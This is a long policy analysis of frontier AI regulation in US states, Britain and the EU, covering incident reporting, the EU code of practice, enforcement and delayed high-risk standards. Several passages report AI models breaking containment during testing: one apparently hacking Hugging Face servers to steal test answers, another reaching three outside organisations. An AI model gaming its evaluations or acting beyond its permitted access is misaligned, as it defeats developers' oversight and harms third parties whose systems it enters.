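Illinois enacted a third law in mid-2026. It also gives companies 72 hours to report incidents, or 24 hours when there may be an imminent danger to life. Its main addition is a mandatory independent third-party audit, which supporters had failed to get into either of the earlier laws, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. An audit would address a weakness of the voluntary commitments, which is that companies have mostly judged their own compliance.

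OpenAI has endorsed the shared approach as the basis for a national standard. This position makes more sense for a company that already publishes a framework, because complying with three similar laws costs it less than complying with three different ones, and the laws also bind competitors that never kept their promise to publish one.

### The hack that nobody had to report

The Hugging Face hack exposed a gap in SB 53, California's AI safety law. State officials decided that the hack fell below the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). SB 53 counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. It also counts a model's deception of its developer, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Stealing test answers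 from another company's servers met neither condition, so OpenAI's disclosure of the hack was voluntary.

Wiener argued that Newsom should have signed the original bill. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reported that OpenAI now wanted stricter rules. Wiener and the sponsors of the New York and Illinois laws also returned to voluntary measures, asking the leading companies on 4 September to agree to an industry-wide safety pact (KTVU, *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact*, 2026). A pact could start sooner than an amendment, but it would depend on the same kind of promise that the Seoul signatories had kept unevenly.

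New bills followed on 7 December. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, describes two of them, neither of which is law yet. AB 1, which the Assembly's speaker supports, would strengthen SB 53. SB 27 goes much further and would limit how much computing power companies can devote to using AI for AI research.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends California's law as a first step that produces evidence for later rules. That aim is reasonable when nobody knows which safeguards will work. But the state can learn only from what companies have to report, and the law did not require a report on the most informative incident of its first year. The Carnegie report itself recommends ensuring that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

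### Washington has not displaced the state laws

President Trump's Executive Order 14365, signed in December 2025, directs the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) warns that some may be struck down as a result. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, and Congress has not passed a statute overriding these three. Both the Carnegie report and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), published in October, still treat them as valid law.

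The federal government has not replaced the voluntary commitments with its own rules. Days before the Illinois bill moved forward, Trump cancelled a plan that would have let the government vet frontier models, according to Developments Today's *Illinois is moving to set a state baseline for frontier model oversight*.

Congress may become more active on AI. According to the Washington Examiner's *Fears rise about models breaking containment following OpenAI hack into Hugging Face* (2026), Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, responded to the hack by calling for mandatory independent testing and mandatory disclosure of security incidents. Democrats won both houses in November 2026 and take control in January. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026), expects hearings and subpoenas on AI. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026), from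 the news site Transformer, says strong legislation is much more likely than before but would still need Trump's signature. A federal law could strengthen the state rules or override them, and these forecasts do not show which is more likely.

### Britain waits for an international agreement

Britain did more than any other country to secure the Seoul commitments, yet it has no binding law on frontier AI. In May 2024 Computer Weekly asked the government when it would push for mandatory commitments, and the department responsible replied that the agreements reached in Seoul "speak for themselves". Labour promised in its manifesto to introduce binding regulation for the few companies developing the most powerful models. It won the general election in July 2024 but has not introduced a bill.

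On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always stay in control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, November 2026) says Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, incident disclosure and independent checks. In September, a parliamentary committee had asked for a British AI bill, but Burnham indicated that international principles should come first (*Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, Business Quarter, December 2026).

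One argument for this order is that most frontier developers are based abroad, and a British law that differed from other countries' laws might delay the release of their products in Britain. But almost two years after the Paris deadline, the government that announced the promises still has no domestic penalty for companies that broke them. In the bargaining model, a company should now expect a British law to be several years away and therefore give it less weight.

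### What moved the legislators

The American laws can look like a punishment for broken promises. SB 53 took effect less than eleven months after the Paris deadline passed in February 2025, far sooner than the fallbacks for bank fees or Do Not Track. In the law's opening findings, legislators also acknowledged that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but concluded that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough.

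SB 1047 is the main evidence against reading SB 53 as a response to the missed Seoul deadline. Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, three months before the Seoul summit and a year before the deadline set there, so California wanted binding rules whether or not the companies kept their commitments. Politics explains most of the difference between the two bills. Carnegie Endowment (2025) links the shift from liability to transparency partly to the controversy over SB 1047, and *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that industry lobbying weakened SB 53 further.

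California and New York passed the first laws months before the escapes of 2026, so the escapes cannot explain those laws either. Legislators were responding to harm they feared, and the escapes gave later legislators a concrete example of it. The Hugging Face hack did much more than any missed deadline to prompt the push to strengthen SB 53.

The voluntary frameworks probably mattered most as a model for the law. SB 53 required companies to publish and follow the kind of framework most leading developers had already written, much as the EU's payments law required banks to use a system they had already built. This helps explain why California could move quickly once Newsom was willing to sign, and why companies that had kept their promise had less reason to resist.

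## The European code of practice for general-purpose AI, 2024 to 2026

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, created duties, set a deadline for a code explaining those duties and gave the Commission a fallback power to write rules itself, all before the drafters had produced any text. California, by contrast, made safety frameworks compulsory after most leading developers had already published them. The EU code was due by 2 May 2025 and appeared on 10 July, 69 days late. The Commission accepted it and wrote no rules of its own, and most of the leading developers signed.

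### Duties that did not wait for the code

Under the Act, a general-purpose AI model is one that can do many different tasks and go into many different products. Article 53 sets basic duties for every company that provides such a model in the EU. The company must document the model, inform the businesses that build on it, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training material.

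Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risks from the most capable models. These providers must evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. All these duties applied from 2 August 2025, whether or not a code existed.

The duties are short and general. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, attribute this to legislators adding general-purpose AI to the bill at a late stage. Formal standards would have taken too long for the Act's timetable, so the legislators asked for a code to fill the gap.

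The EU AI Act's *Article 56* sets out the procedure:

1. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, organises the drafting. It may invite all providers to take part, while academics, campaign groups and others "may support the process".
2. The code must be ready by 2 May 2025 at the latest.
3. The AI Office and the AI Board, which represents the member states, assess whether the code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55, and publish the result.
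4. If a code "cannot be finalised" by 2 August 2025, or the AI Office finds it inadequate, the Commission "may" write common rules through an implementing act.

### Two dates and one "may"

Article 56 attached no consequence to missing the May date. The fallback became available only from the August date, so the drafters had 92 days of slack. This meant a regulator would not have to discard a good code that was a few weeks from completion, but everyone involved could also see in advance that the first deadline was soft.

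The duties began on the same day in August that the code was due, so if the code had collapsed, companies would probably have had to comply for some time with neither a code nor common rules. The Commission could have drafted common rules in advance, but it would still have needed approval from a committee of member states, and it had been 18 months late with a similar task under the medical device law.

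The gap would have had limited effect, because the AI Office could not enforce the duties until 2 August 2026, or until August 2027 for models already on the market.

The word "may" left the Commission free to do nothing, so a threat of legal action like the one over the late device rules would not have worked here.

The Commission also had a reason to find the code adequate. Legally, the AI Office is the Commission, so the same body organised the drafting and judged the result. If it had found the code inadequate, it would have had to write a replacement. The AI Board provides some check. Under a later amendment, the Commission makes the assessment itself but must take "utmost account" of the Board's opinion.

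Article 56 can be read as still allowing the Commission to replace the code with common rules, even in 2027, if it decides that the code no longer works. The August date applies to an unfinished code, but the wording on an inadequate code gives no date. The article also requires regular monitoring of whether the code achieves its objectives.

### Thirteen experts hold the pen

In the bank fee talks, the industry controlled the draft and could stall by offering too little. For the AI code, the European Commission had 13 independent experts write the draft, and they received comments from more than 1,000 companies, academics, campaigners and others, according to the Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* gives most of the dates.

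| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 July 2024 | Commission opens a consultation |
| 14 November 2024 | First draft |
| 19 December 2024 | Second draft |
| 11 March 2025 | Third draft, with comments until 30 March |
| 2 May 2025 | First legal date passes without a code |
| 10 July 2025 | Final text |
| 1 August 2025 | Commission and AI Board find the code adequate |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties begin, and the fallback would have become available |

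The experts produced the second draft 35 days after the first. Most of the delay came later, in the 121 days between the third draft and the final text. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a lobbying paper in the German parliament's register, had forecast a finished code by April.

Because other people drafted the code, companies could not delay it by refusing to write it. They could still refuse to sign it, and a voluntary code that the largest developers ignored would have been of little use to the Commission, so their objections mattered. Under the bargaining model, a regulator in this position has reason to soften the text.

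### Copyright and risk

The copyright dispute was about crawlers, the programs that collect web pages for training. Many websites have a robots.txt file that lists the pages crawlers should not visit. Publishers and other rights-holders argued that this file gave them too little control because it was not designed for copyright. They wanted strict technical measures, while AI companies wanted more freedom.

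*The European Union's AI code of practice* (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025), a briefing for the European Parliament, adds that the rights-holders could not agree on a replacement, although at least six other standards existed. Under the final code, companies must obey robots.txt and "other appropriate" machine-readable signals, but there is still room to argue about which other signals are appropriate.

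The argument over risk was about how much to prescribe. The final safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, and a company that follows it has to:

1. Identify the model's systemic risks. Four are compulsory: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people.
2. Test what the model can do, including when it has tools and can act over many steps, and estimate the harm that could follow.
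3. Compare the results with risk levels that the company set beforehand, leaving a safety margin for what the tests may have missed.
4. Restrict or hold back the model if the risk is unacceptable, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.
5. Keep monitoring the model after release and report serious incidents.

Companies must also involve outside evaluators, a provision that Verfassungsblog's *The GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) calls controversial. Otherwise the steps resemble the safety frameworks that developers promised at Seoul. Each company still decides how much risk is acceptable, but it can no longer leave out a whole category of risk, such as loss of control.

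### What changed before publication

The third draft divided the code into its final three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. This separated the duties that apply to all providers from those that apply only to the few with the most advanced models. Marcelin and Apraxine report that the first three drafts did not satisfy the people consulted. Campaigners and some large technology companies saw improvements in the final draft, though the campaigners were still dissatisfied. The finished code has 12 commitments, divided into 40 measures.

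The code has no formal performance indicators, although under Article 56 a code should include them "as appropriate". Without them, the AI Office has less evidence for judging whether the code is working.

Lobbying and lack of time may both have pushed the experts towards looser wording, and it is hard to tell which mattered more. When drafters are already late, the quickest way to settle a dispute over method is to let each company choose its own and justify the choice. The final code often does this. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that providers select safeguards they consider "appropriate" or in line with the "state of the art". However, the final code kept the provisions on outside evaluators, so the experts did not remove everything companies disliked.

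### Accepted with a day to spare

The Commission published its opinion on 1 August 2025, the last day before the fallback would have become available. CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance* reports that the Commission found the code "adequately covers" Articles 53 and 55. The Commission noted the missing performance indicators but considered the reporting commitments good enough for now. It expects the AI Office to coordinate an update at least every two years, or sooner if the technology, new risks or experience of enforcement require one.

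Neither condition for common rules was therefore met, so the Commission never had to decide whether to issue them. It could also have approved the code through an implementing act that gave it "general validity" across the EU, but it still describes the code as a voluntary tool.

The fallback may have helped the drafters finish before August, but the evidence is weak because the duties began then, which gave everyone a reason to finish anyway. Companies wanted to know how to comply, and the Commission wanted guidance in place. The delay was short compared with those of earlier codes. Britain's refund code was eight months late, and Europe's RFID framework was nearly nine.

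### Who signed

The Commission invited companies to sign the code on 17 July 2025, a week after its publication. On 1 August, Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported the first total of some 26 signatories. By September 2026, the list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* had shrunk to 21 full signatories and one partial signatory, but it still included the best-known companies.

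| Position | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed the whole code | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and 13 others, including Aleph Alpha and Black Forest Labs |
| Signed only the safety and security chapter | xAI |
| Refused | Meta |

Other companies, including the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek, are also missing from the list, though they did not refuse as publicly as Meta.

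xAI's choice is unusual. Article 56 lets providers of less risky models sign up only to the basic duties, but it does not mention a company that takes on the safety chapter and leaves out the rest. Verfassungsblog had asked whether the Commission would allow companies to pick chapters. A strict rule would have kept the code in one piece, at the risk of losing signatures. The Commission listed xAI's partial signature and stated that the company must prove its compliance on transparency and copyright by other means.

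Companies' decisions on signing the code only partly match their records on the Seoul commitments. Mistral signed the whole code although it had published no safety framework under those commitments, while Meta had published one but refused to sign. This suggests that companies weighed things besides safety, such as the copyright chapter and their relations with the Commission.

### What a refusal costs

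Although Meta refused to sign the code, it must still meet the Act's duties and show that its own way of meeting them is good enough. Wilson Sonsini's *EU Releases Final Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) warned that companies that do not sign may face closer scrutiny.

Lawyers disagree about how much protection signing the code gives. Gardhouse and colleagues write that following the code brings a presumption of conformity, the same benefit a toymaker gets from following a cited standard. The law blog Technology's Legal Edge says it does not. The blog's reading fits the Act better, because the Act reserves that presumption for harmonised standards and lets companies use a code only to demonstrate compliance. In practice, a signatory can expect the AI Office to check whether it follows the code, while a company that refused to sign may first have to defend its whole method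 of complying.

According to *The AI Act's GPAI Code*, the European Commission takes companies' commitments under the code into account when enforcing the AI Act.

The Commission also offered signatories an informal year of leniency. If they did not follow the whole code immediately, the AI Office would assume good faith and help them comply. The offer was less useful than it sounded, because the AI Office could not fine anyone during that first year, whether or not they had signed.

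A more lasting problem became visible when enforcement began. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office expects a company either to have signed the code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". If he is right, the AI Office measures companies against the code even if they rejected it. A company would then gain little by staying out, much as the earlier theory predicts for a code backed by an underlying duty.

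### Too heavy, too weak or too late

Companies began objecting to the code's burden long before the final text. The lobbying paper in the German register called the second draft's rules "overly prescriptive, unnecessary and possibly dangerous" and warned that they would hold back European innovation. In July 2025, some technology companies' representatives still argued that the final measures went beyond the Act. This objection is legally serious because a code that explains a duty should not add to it.

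According to the law firm Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*, the code's stated purpose is to help companies meet existing duties without creating new ones. The code's defenders can also point out that signing is voluntary and that the most demanding chapter applies to only a handful of companies, most of which already had a safety framework. But the freedom not to sign matters less now that the AI Office seems to assess every company against the same three chapters, whether or not it signed. A non-signatory that disagrees with a measure may have to persuade the regulator, or eventually a court, that the Act does not require it.

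Critics on the other side thought the experts had conceded too much. As the drafting neared its end, some complained that several large American developers had privileged access and too much influence over the text. Gardhouse and colleagues repeat this charge, but they cite a June 2025 article that one of them, Oueslati, co-wrote, so their paper does not independently confirm it.

Their analysis of the code's text is more useful. It finds that the code requires companies to assess the risk of losing control of a model but gives little concrete guidance on preventing it. For example, the code does not discuss emergency stops for AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. This gap looks more serious after the escapes of 2026.

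The case for loose wording is that nobody knew in 2025 which safeguards would work, and a detailed list could have become obsolete within months. The FDA's experts had raised the same worry about device standards. A competent regulator can still hold developers to a high standard under flexible wording by challenging weak justifications. The code's strength therefore depends more on the AI Office than it would if the text set fixed tests.

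Many European companies wanted more time, and some pressed for a two-year pause. Their objection to the code's timing was fair, because the Act had allowed about three months between the finished code and the start of the duties, but companies got 23 days. When the code appeared, the Commission had also not yet published its guidelines on which models the rules covered or the template for summarising training data.

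The Commission replied that the Act's legal dates would not move, but it was open to discussing when companies should start applying the code and suggested the end of 2025. Companies had been able to read drafts since November 2024, and the year without enforcement gave them time to finish preparing. This largely answers the complaint for big developers, but less so for small providers, which had fewer lawyers to follow four versions of the text. The EU did later postpone its rules for high-risk AI systems, where the supporting standards were much later than this code.

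### A second code on AI-generated content

The Act also provides for a code on marking AI-generated content, such as synthetic images and voices. The Commission published a first draft in December 2025. The duty to mark this content began on 2 August 2026, the day the AI Office gained its powers over models (Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026)).

The law sets no deadline for this second code. The Commission may write common rules if it finds the code inadequate, but not merely because the code is late. The limited reach of OpenAI's watermark suggests that the legal duty may have mattered more than the code.

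### Enforcement begins

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and request access to them. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit doing this work had 36 staff. That is a small team for checking the safety claims of some of the world's richest technology companies, although only a few providers have models with systemic risk.

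The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to do so. The requests included additional questions for companies whose models carry systemic risk. Mätzler describes the Office's earlier approach as "very cooperative", and thinks the requests show that it now expects companies to have their documents ready. The Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

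The Hugging Face hack and a similar escape by an Anthropic model, which had gained access to three outside organisations, soon became the main test of the Commission's powers. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that Regnier also raised the possibility of restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model in an extreme case.

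In October the AI Office asked both companies about the incidents. It had found the documents they voluntarily disclosed insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. Later questions covered the number of incidents, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

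This is more than California obtained under its own law, which did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face hack. The European regulator could ask because its general power to request information does not depend on an incident meeting a fixed threshold, but proving a breach is harder than requesting information.

### Whether the Act covers a failed test

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was studying the replies. The Commission had therefore announced no formal proceedings, findings or fines against either company over the incidents by 6 December 2026. As of September, it had not announced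 a revision of the code either, and its website still offered the July 2025 text.

The main legal obstacle is the Act's exemption for research, since both incidents happened during testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the escapes could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Legal experts had questioned in October whether the Act applies to internal research.

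Both companies signed the code, and its safety chapter covers risks during development as well as after release. This may not help the Commission much, because the code explains existing duties and creates no new ones. If the exemption covers these tests, a company might break a commitment in the code without breaking the law. If the duty applies to the tests, the AI Office can use the code as a detailed account of what the companies should have done.

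Campaigners want the Commission to go further. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter from three organisations, supported by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, that calls for full enforcement of the Act and the code, starting with evaluations and going as far as fines and removing models from the market. The letter points out that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and asks the EU to build the capacity to check details such as test results and the computing power used in training.

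The letter's request for more capacity is better supported than its request for immediate fines. The Commission already has the legal powers the letter wants it to use, but it cannot use them well unless it can check whether what a company tells it is true. Immediate fines would be harder to justify while it is unclear what the research exemption covers, and if the Commission lost in court, the AI Office could end up with less authority over testing than companies now assume it has.

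## Late standards for high-risk AI and the postponed rules, 2023 to 2026

The EU accepted its code for general-purpose AI late but kept the matching duties on schedule. The AI Act's duties for high-risk AI systems depend on harmonised standards, which were so late that the EU postponed the duties. An AI system counts as high-risk if it does a job that the Act lists as sensitive, such as screening job applicants or scoring credit, or if it helps keep a regulated product, such as a lift, safe. The main duties fall on the company that supplies the system and are separate from the duties on frontier models, which the EU did not postpone in this way.

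### A request sent before the law was finished

The Commission sent its standardisation request on 22 May 2023, when the AI Act was still a proposal. CEN and CENELEC, which had refused the first request for device standards, accepted this one. They had until 30 April 2025 to deliver, 15 months before the first high-risk duties were due to begin.

The request covered ten topics. Eight concerned the AI system: risk management, data quality, logging, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The other two were the supplier's quality management and the procedure for checking that a system complies.

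Software that ranks job applicants shows why firms wanted the standards. Its maker must examine the training data for biases that could lead to discrimination, but the Act does not say which tests to run or how large a difference between groups is too large.

In September 2024, CEN and CENELEC reported significant delays to the Commission. By April 2025 they were saying publicly that the standards would not be ready until 2026, according to Euronews (2025). That June, the Commission replaced its request with one that matched the final Act. The new request nevertheless set a deadline of 31 August 2025, only ten weeks away.

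### Why the drafting took so long

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) calls the subject "technically complex and novel". There is no settled way to measure whether hiring software is fair, for example, whereas engineers have tested electrical equipment for generations. The standards must protect fundamental rights as well as health and safety, and include verifiable criteria where possible.

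The drafters could not rely on existing texts as much as the device committees had. The Commission allowed them to use international standards only where these were compatible with the Act's purpose and approach. They had also worked for more than a year before the Act was final.

CEN and CENELEC bring together the national standards bodies of 34 countries and work by consensus, which is slow when members disagree. They also seem to have had few spare experts. To speed up the most delayed drafts, they chose people who were already working on them.

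The effort to speed up the late standards began in October 2025. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an "exceptional package of measures" meant to make the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. A small group would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The law firm CMS reports that the package also cut the number of stages before publication. According to CMS, several members of the technical committee warned that the package could damage consensus and have "serious unintended consequences".

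Their warning deserves some weight, because a smaller group gives outsiders less chance to influence rules that affect people's rights. Someone had already complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions, after questioning the Commission about transparency and the range of experts on the committee. In November 2026 the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to be more open (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

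### One standard in the Official Journal

CEN and CENELEC adopted the first of the standards, EN 18286 on quality management, on 12 July 2026. The Commission cited it on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. The citation took three months, compared with a year or more for many device standards.

| Topic | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Quality management | Cited on 14 October 2026 |
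| Data quality, including bias | Draft standard on bias opened for public comment in October |
| Risk management, logging, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, compliance checks | In development, none cited |

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) calls the first standard "a fundamental step". But the standard covers how a company organises its work, so the maker of the hiring software still has no cited test for bias. Napolitano's *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* (2026) argues that the standards' interpretation of fairness will in effect determine what compliance means.

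The bias standard is unlikely to be finished by the end of 2026, because its drafters still have to deal with the public comments. In January 2026, several standards were not expected until April 2027. If the Commission takes three months to cite a standard that arrives that April, companies will have four or five months to apply it before the postponed duties begin. The standardisation request expires on 28 February 2027 unless the Commission extends it again.

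### The fallback that the Commission did not use

Article 41 of the AI Act lets the Commission write common specifications for high-risk AI. Its conditions resemble those in the EU's later toy law:

1. The Commission must have requested a standard. The standards bodies must then have refused the request, missed its deadline, or produced a text that does not comply with it or does too little for fundamental rights.
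2. There must be no cited standard for the same requirements, and no prospect of one "within a reasonable period".
3. The Commission must tell the EU's standards committee that these conditions are met, consult the Act's advisory forum, and win a vote of member states.

As with medical devices, following common specifications brings a presumption of conformity.

The missed August 2025 deadline satisfied the first condition. The second was debatable, because the standards bodies were still promising texts for 2026. The advisory forum was a more practical obstacle. It did not exist in June 2025, and it was still electing its chairs and adopting its rules of procedure at its second meeting in November 2026, as Uuk reports. The Commission was partly responsible for this delay, because it appoints the forum's members.

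The Commission has announced no common specifications for high-risk AI. In October 2025, its officials told EU lawmakers that they lacked the time and resources to write them, according to Bertuzzi's *EU Commission not considering mandatory requirements despite AI standards delays* (2025). In January 2026, CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards* reported that the Commission was planning non-binding guidelines in case the standards were still missing in 2027.

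The shortage of resources is a believable explanation, and may also explain why the Commission wrote so few specifications for devices. The shortage of time is less convincing as a lasting reason, because the Commission proposed postponing the duties a month after its officials gave that explanation, yet still preferred guidelines in January. Guidelines are easier to issue because they need no vote, but they don't give companies a presumption of conformity. Uncertainty about how to draft common specifications may also have discouraged the Commission, since Kommerskollegium describes the process as unclear.

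### From a conditional start to fixed dates

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to the Act. The high-risk duties would begin only after the Commission had confirmed that enough support was available. This support could consist of standards, common specifications or official guidance, so the Commission could have confirmed this without a full set of standards. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, sets out the notice periods and final limits.

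Parliament and the Council rejected the conditional start, as the law firm A&O Shearman notes, and turned the Commission's latest possible start dates into fixed ones.

| | Original start | Commission's proposal | Adopted law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 6 months after confirmation, by 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
| Regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 12 months after confirmation, by 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |

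The two institutions agreed on these dates early, but other disputes held up the law. Bracy reports in *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms* that 12 hours of talks ended without a deal on 29 April 2026. Negotiators reached a deal in May. The European Parliament approved it on 16 June and the Council on 29 June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

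The law took effect on 27 July, six days before the first duties would have begun, so the EU avoided a legal gap like the one in the euro payments project.

### Why a conditional start rewards delay

Under the Commission's proposal, each month's delay in confirming support would have postponed companies' duties by a month, up to the final limit. The examples below use invented confirmation dates for the listed uses.

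| Commission confirms support | Start under the proposal | Start under the adopted law | Time to prepare under the adopted law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | 1 July 2027 | 2 December 2027 | 11 months |
| 1 April 2027 | 1 October 2027 | 2 December 2027 | 8 months |
| 1 September 2027 | 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 | 3 months |

If support arrived in April instead of January, the proposal would have postponed the duties by three months. Under the adopted law, the duties start on the same date despite the delay and companies have three months less to prepare, so a company with experts on a drafting committee has more reason to help finish the standard. The proposal would have rewarded delay until June 2027, after which the final limit would have set the start date.

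The Commission estimated that changing the timeline would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million in administrative costs, so they stood to gain from delay. That does not show that anyone deliberately delayed the standards, which were already late before the Commission proposed a conditional start and which many companies wanted.

A conditional start gives companies some time with the finished compliance tools before the rules apply, unless the final deadline arrives first, but they can't know the date in advance. CADE's *EU’s Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules* called this "a moving target", since the Commission could have started the countdown early. A fixed date lets companies plan their budgets but does not guarantee that the standards will be ready by then.

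Business groups disagreed about how to set the start date. SME United, which represents small firms, wanted it tied to standards and guidance. CCIA Europe, a technology trade association, asked for the fixed dates that the EU eventually adopted. The telecoms groups Connect Europe and GSMA wanted a full year after the standards were in place.

Fixing the dates ruled out an earlier start, because legislators chose the latest dates the proposal allowed. Under the Commission's proposal, the duties for listed uses would have started about five months sooner if the Commission had confirmed that support was available at the end of 2026. Such an early confirmation is unlikely given the slow progress on standards, so the public probably lost little.

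A fixed date also discourages delay only if companies believe it will hold. The EU has already postponed this date because the standards were not ready, and they could still be unfinished in late 2027. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) says the Commission should have support ready in time "to avoid further delays", but it sets no penalty if that does not happen.

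### The case for postponement

The legislators mainly argued that missing standards had made compliance harder and more expensive than expected. *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025), which draws on interviews with 23 European organisations developing AI, calls harmonised standards "the cornerstone of efficient EU AI Act compliance".

Companies could legally have used their own methods to comply, as medical device makers did. But device makers often had an established international standard to follow, even when the Commission had not cited the European version. Makers of hiring software have much less guidance, so the argument for waiting is stronger for high-risk AI than it was for devices.

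Some manufacturers would also have had to pay an outside certifier. Certain product laws let manufacturers avoid outside certification if they follow harmonised standards. But if the product contains high-risk AI, they can do this only if standards or common specifications cover all of the Act's requirements for the system.

Another argument for postponement was that national authorities and certifiers were not ready. Certifiers matter for regulated products, and the new law lets certifiers already approved under other product rules assess AI for 18 months while they apply for approval under the AI Act. But among the listed uses, only biometric systems, such as facial recognition, can currently need a certifier. A shortage of certifiers is therefore a poor reason to postpone the duties on hiring software, although those duties would still have been hard to enforce without a national authority.

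### The case against

The consumer group BEUC objected to the delay, and many campaign groups and citizens who answered the Commission's consultation saw no need to change the timetable. As an example of the harm at stake, Napolitano cites 2025 findings by equality bodies in the Netherlands and France that Facebook's system for showing job adverts discriminated by gender. Existing discrimination law therefore still protects people while the AI Act's duties are on hold. But those findings followed an outside investigation of a system already in use, whereas the Act requires companies to look for bias before they sell a system.

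Some systems may be exempt from the duties for much longer than 16 months. If a company puts a high-risk system on the market before the duties start, it can keep selling that system without meeting them, as long as it does not significantly change the design. Hiring software launched in November 2027 could therefore stay on sale unchanged for years. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

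Workers around machinery face a different uncertainty because the amendments moved machinery out of the Act's direct high-risk rules. The Commission must write equivalent safeguards into the EU's machinery law by August 2028. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, describe a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a person and leaves no record of what went wrong. They accept that manufacturers can use AI Act standards in the meantime, but argue that standards cannot create protections the law does not guarantee.

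Postponing the rules also penalises companies that prepared on time. A supplier that tested its software and hired compliance staff for August 2026 had already spent money that a slower rival could keep until late 2027. Banks that moved early to common euro payments complained of a similar disadvantage.

The Commission also benefited from the postponement, because it, rather than the standards bodies, was responsible for some of the missing support. Its guidelines on which systems count as high-risk were due by 2 February 2026. CADE's *EU Commission to delay high risk AI guidance* reported a second missed deadline, and the Commission released only a draft on 19 May, according to Duball's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*.

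Postponing some duties was probably sensible, since enforcing them in August 2026 would have meant penalising firms under tests that did not exist. The case for postponing all of them is weaker, because a company can keep logs and write clear instructions for users without an agreed measure of fairness. The Commission did not publish a separate impact assessment, which might have compared a partial delay with the full one, arguing that the changes were technical.

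### Frontier models kept their dates

The law firm Cooley points out that the amendments did not delay the duties on general-purpose AI models or the AI Office's enforcement powers. A frontier developer that also sells hiring software has until December 2027 to meet the high-risk duties for that software, but gets no extra time to meet the duties for the underlying model.

Frontier developers got one short extension. Companies whose generative AI systems were on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to start marking their output in a machine-readable way. The Commission had proposed six extra months, and legislators cut this to four.

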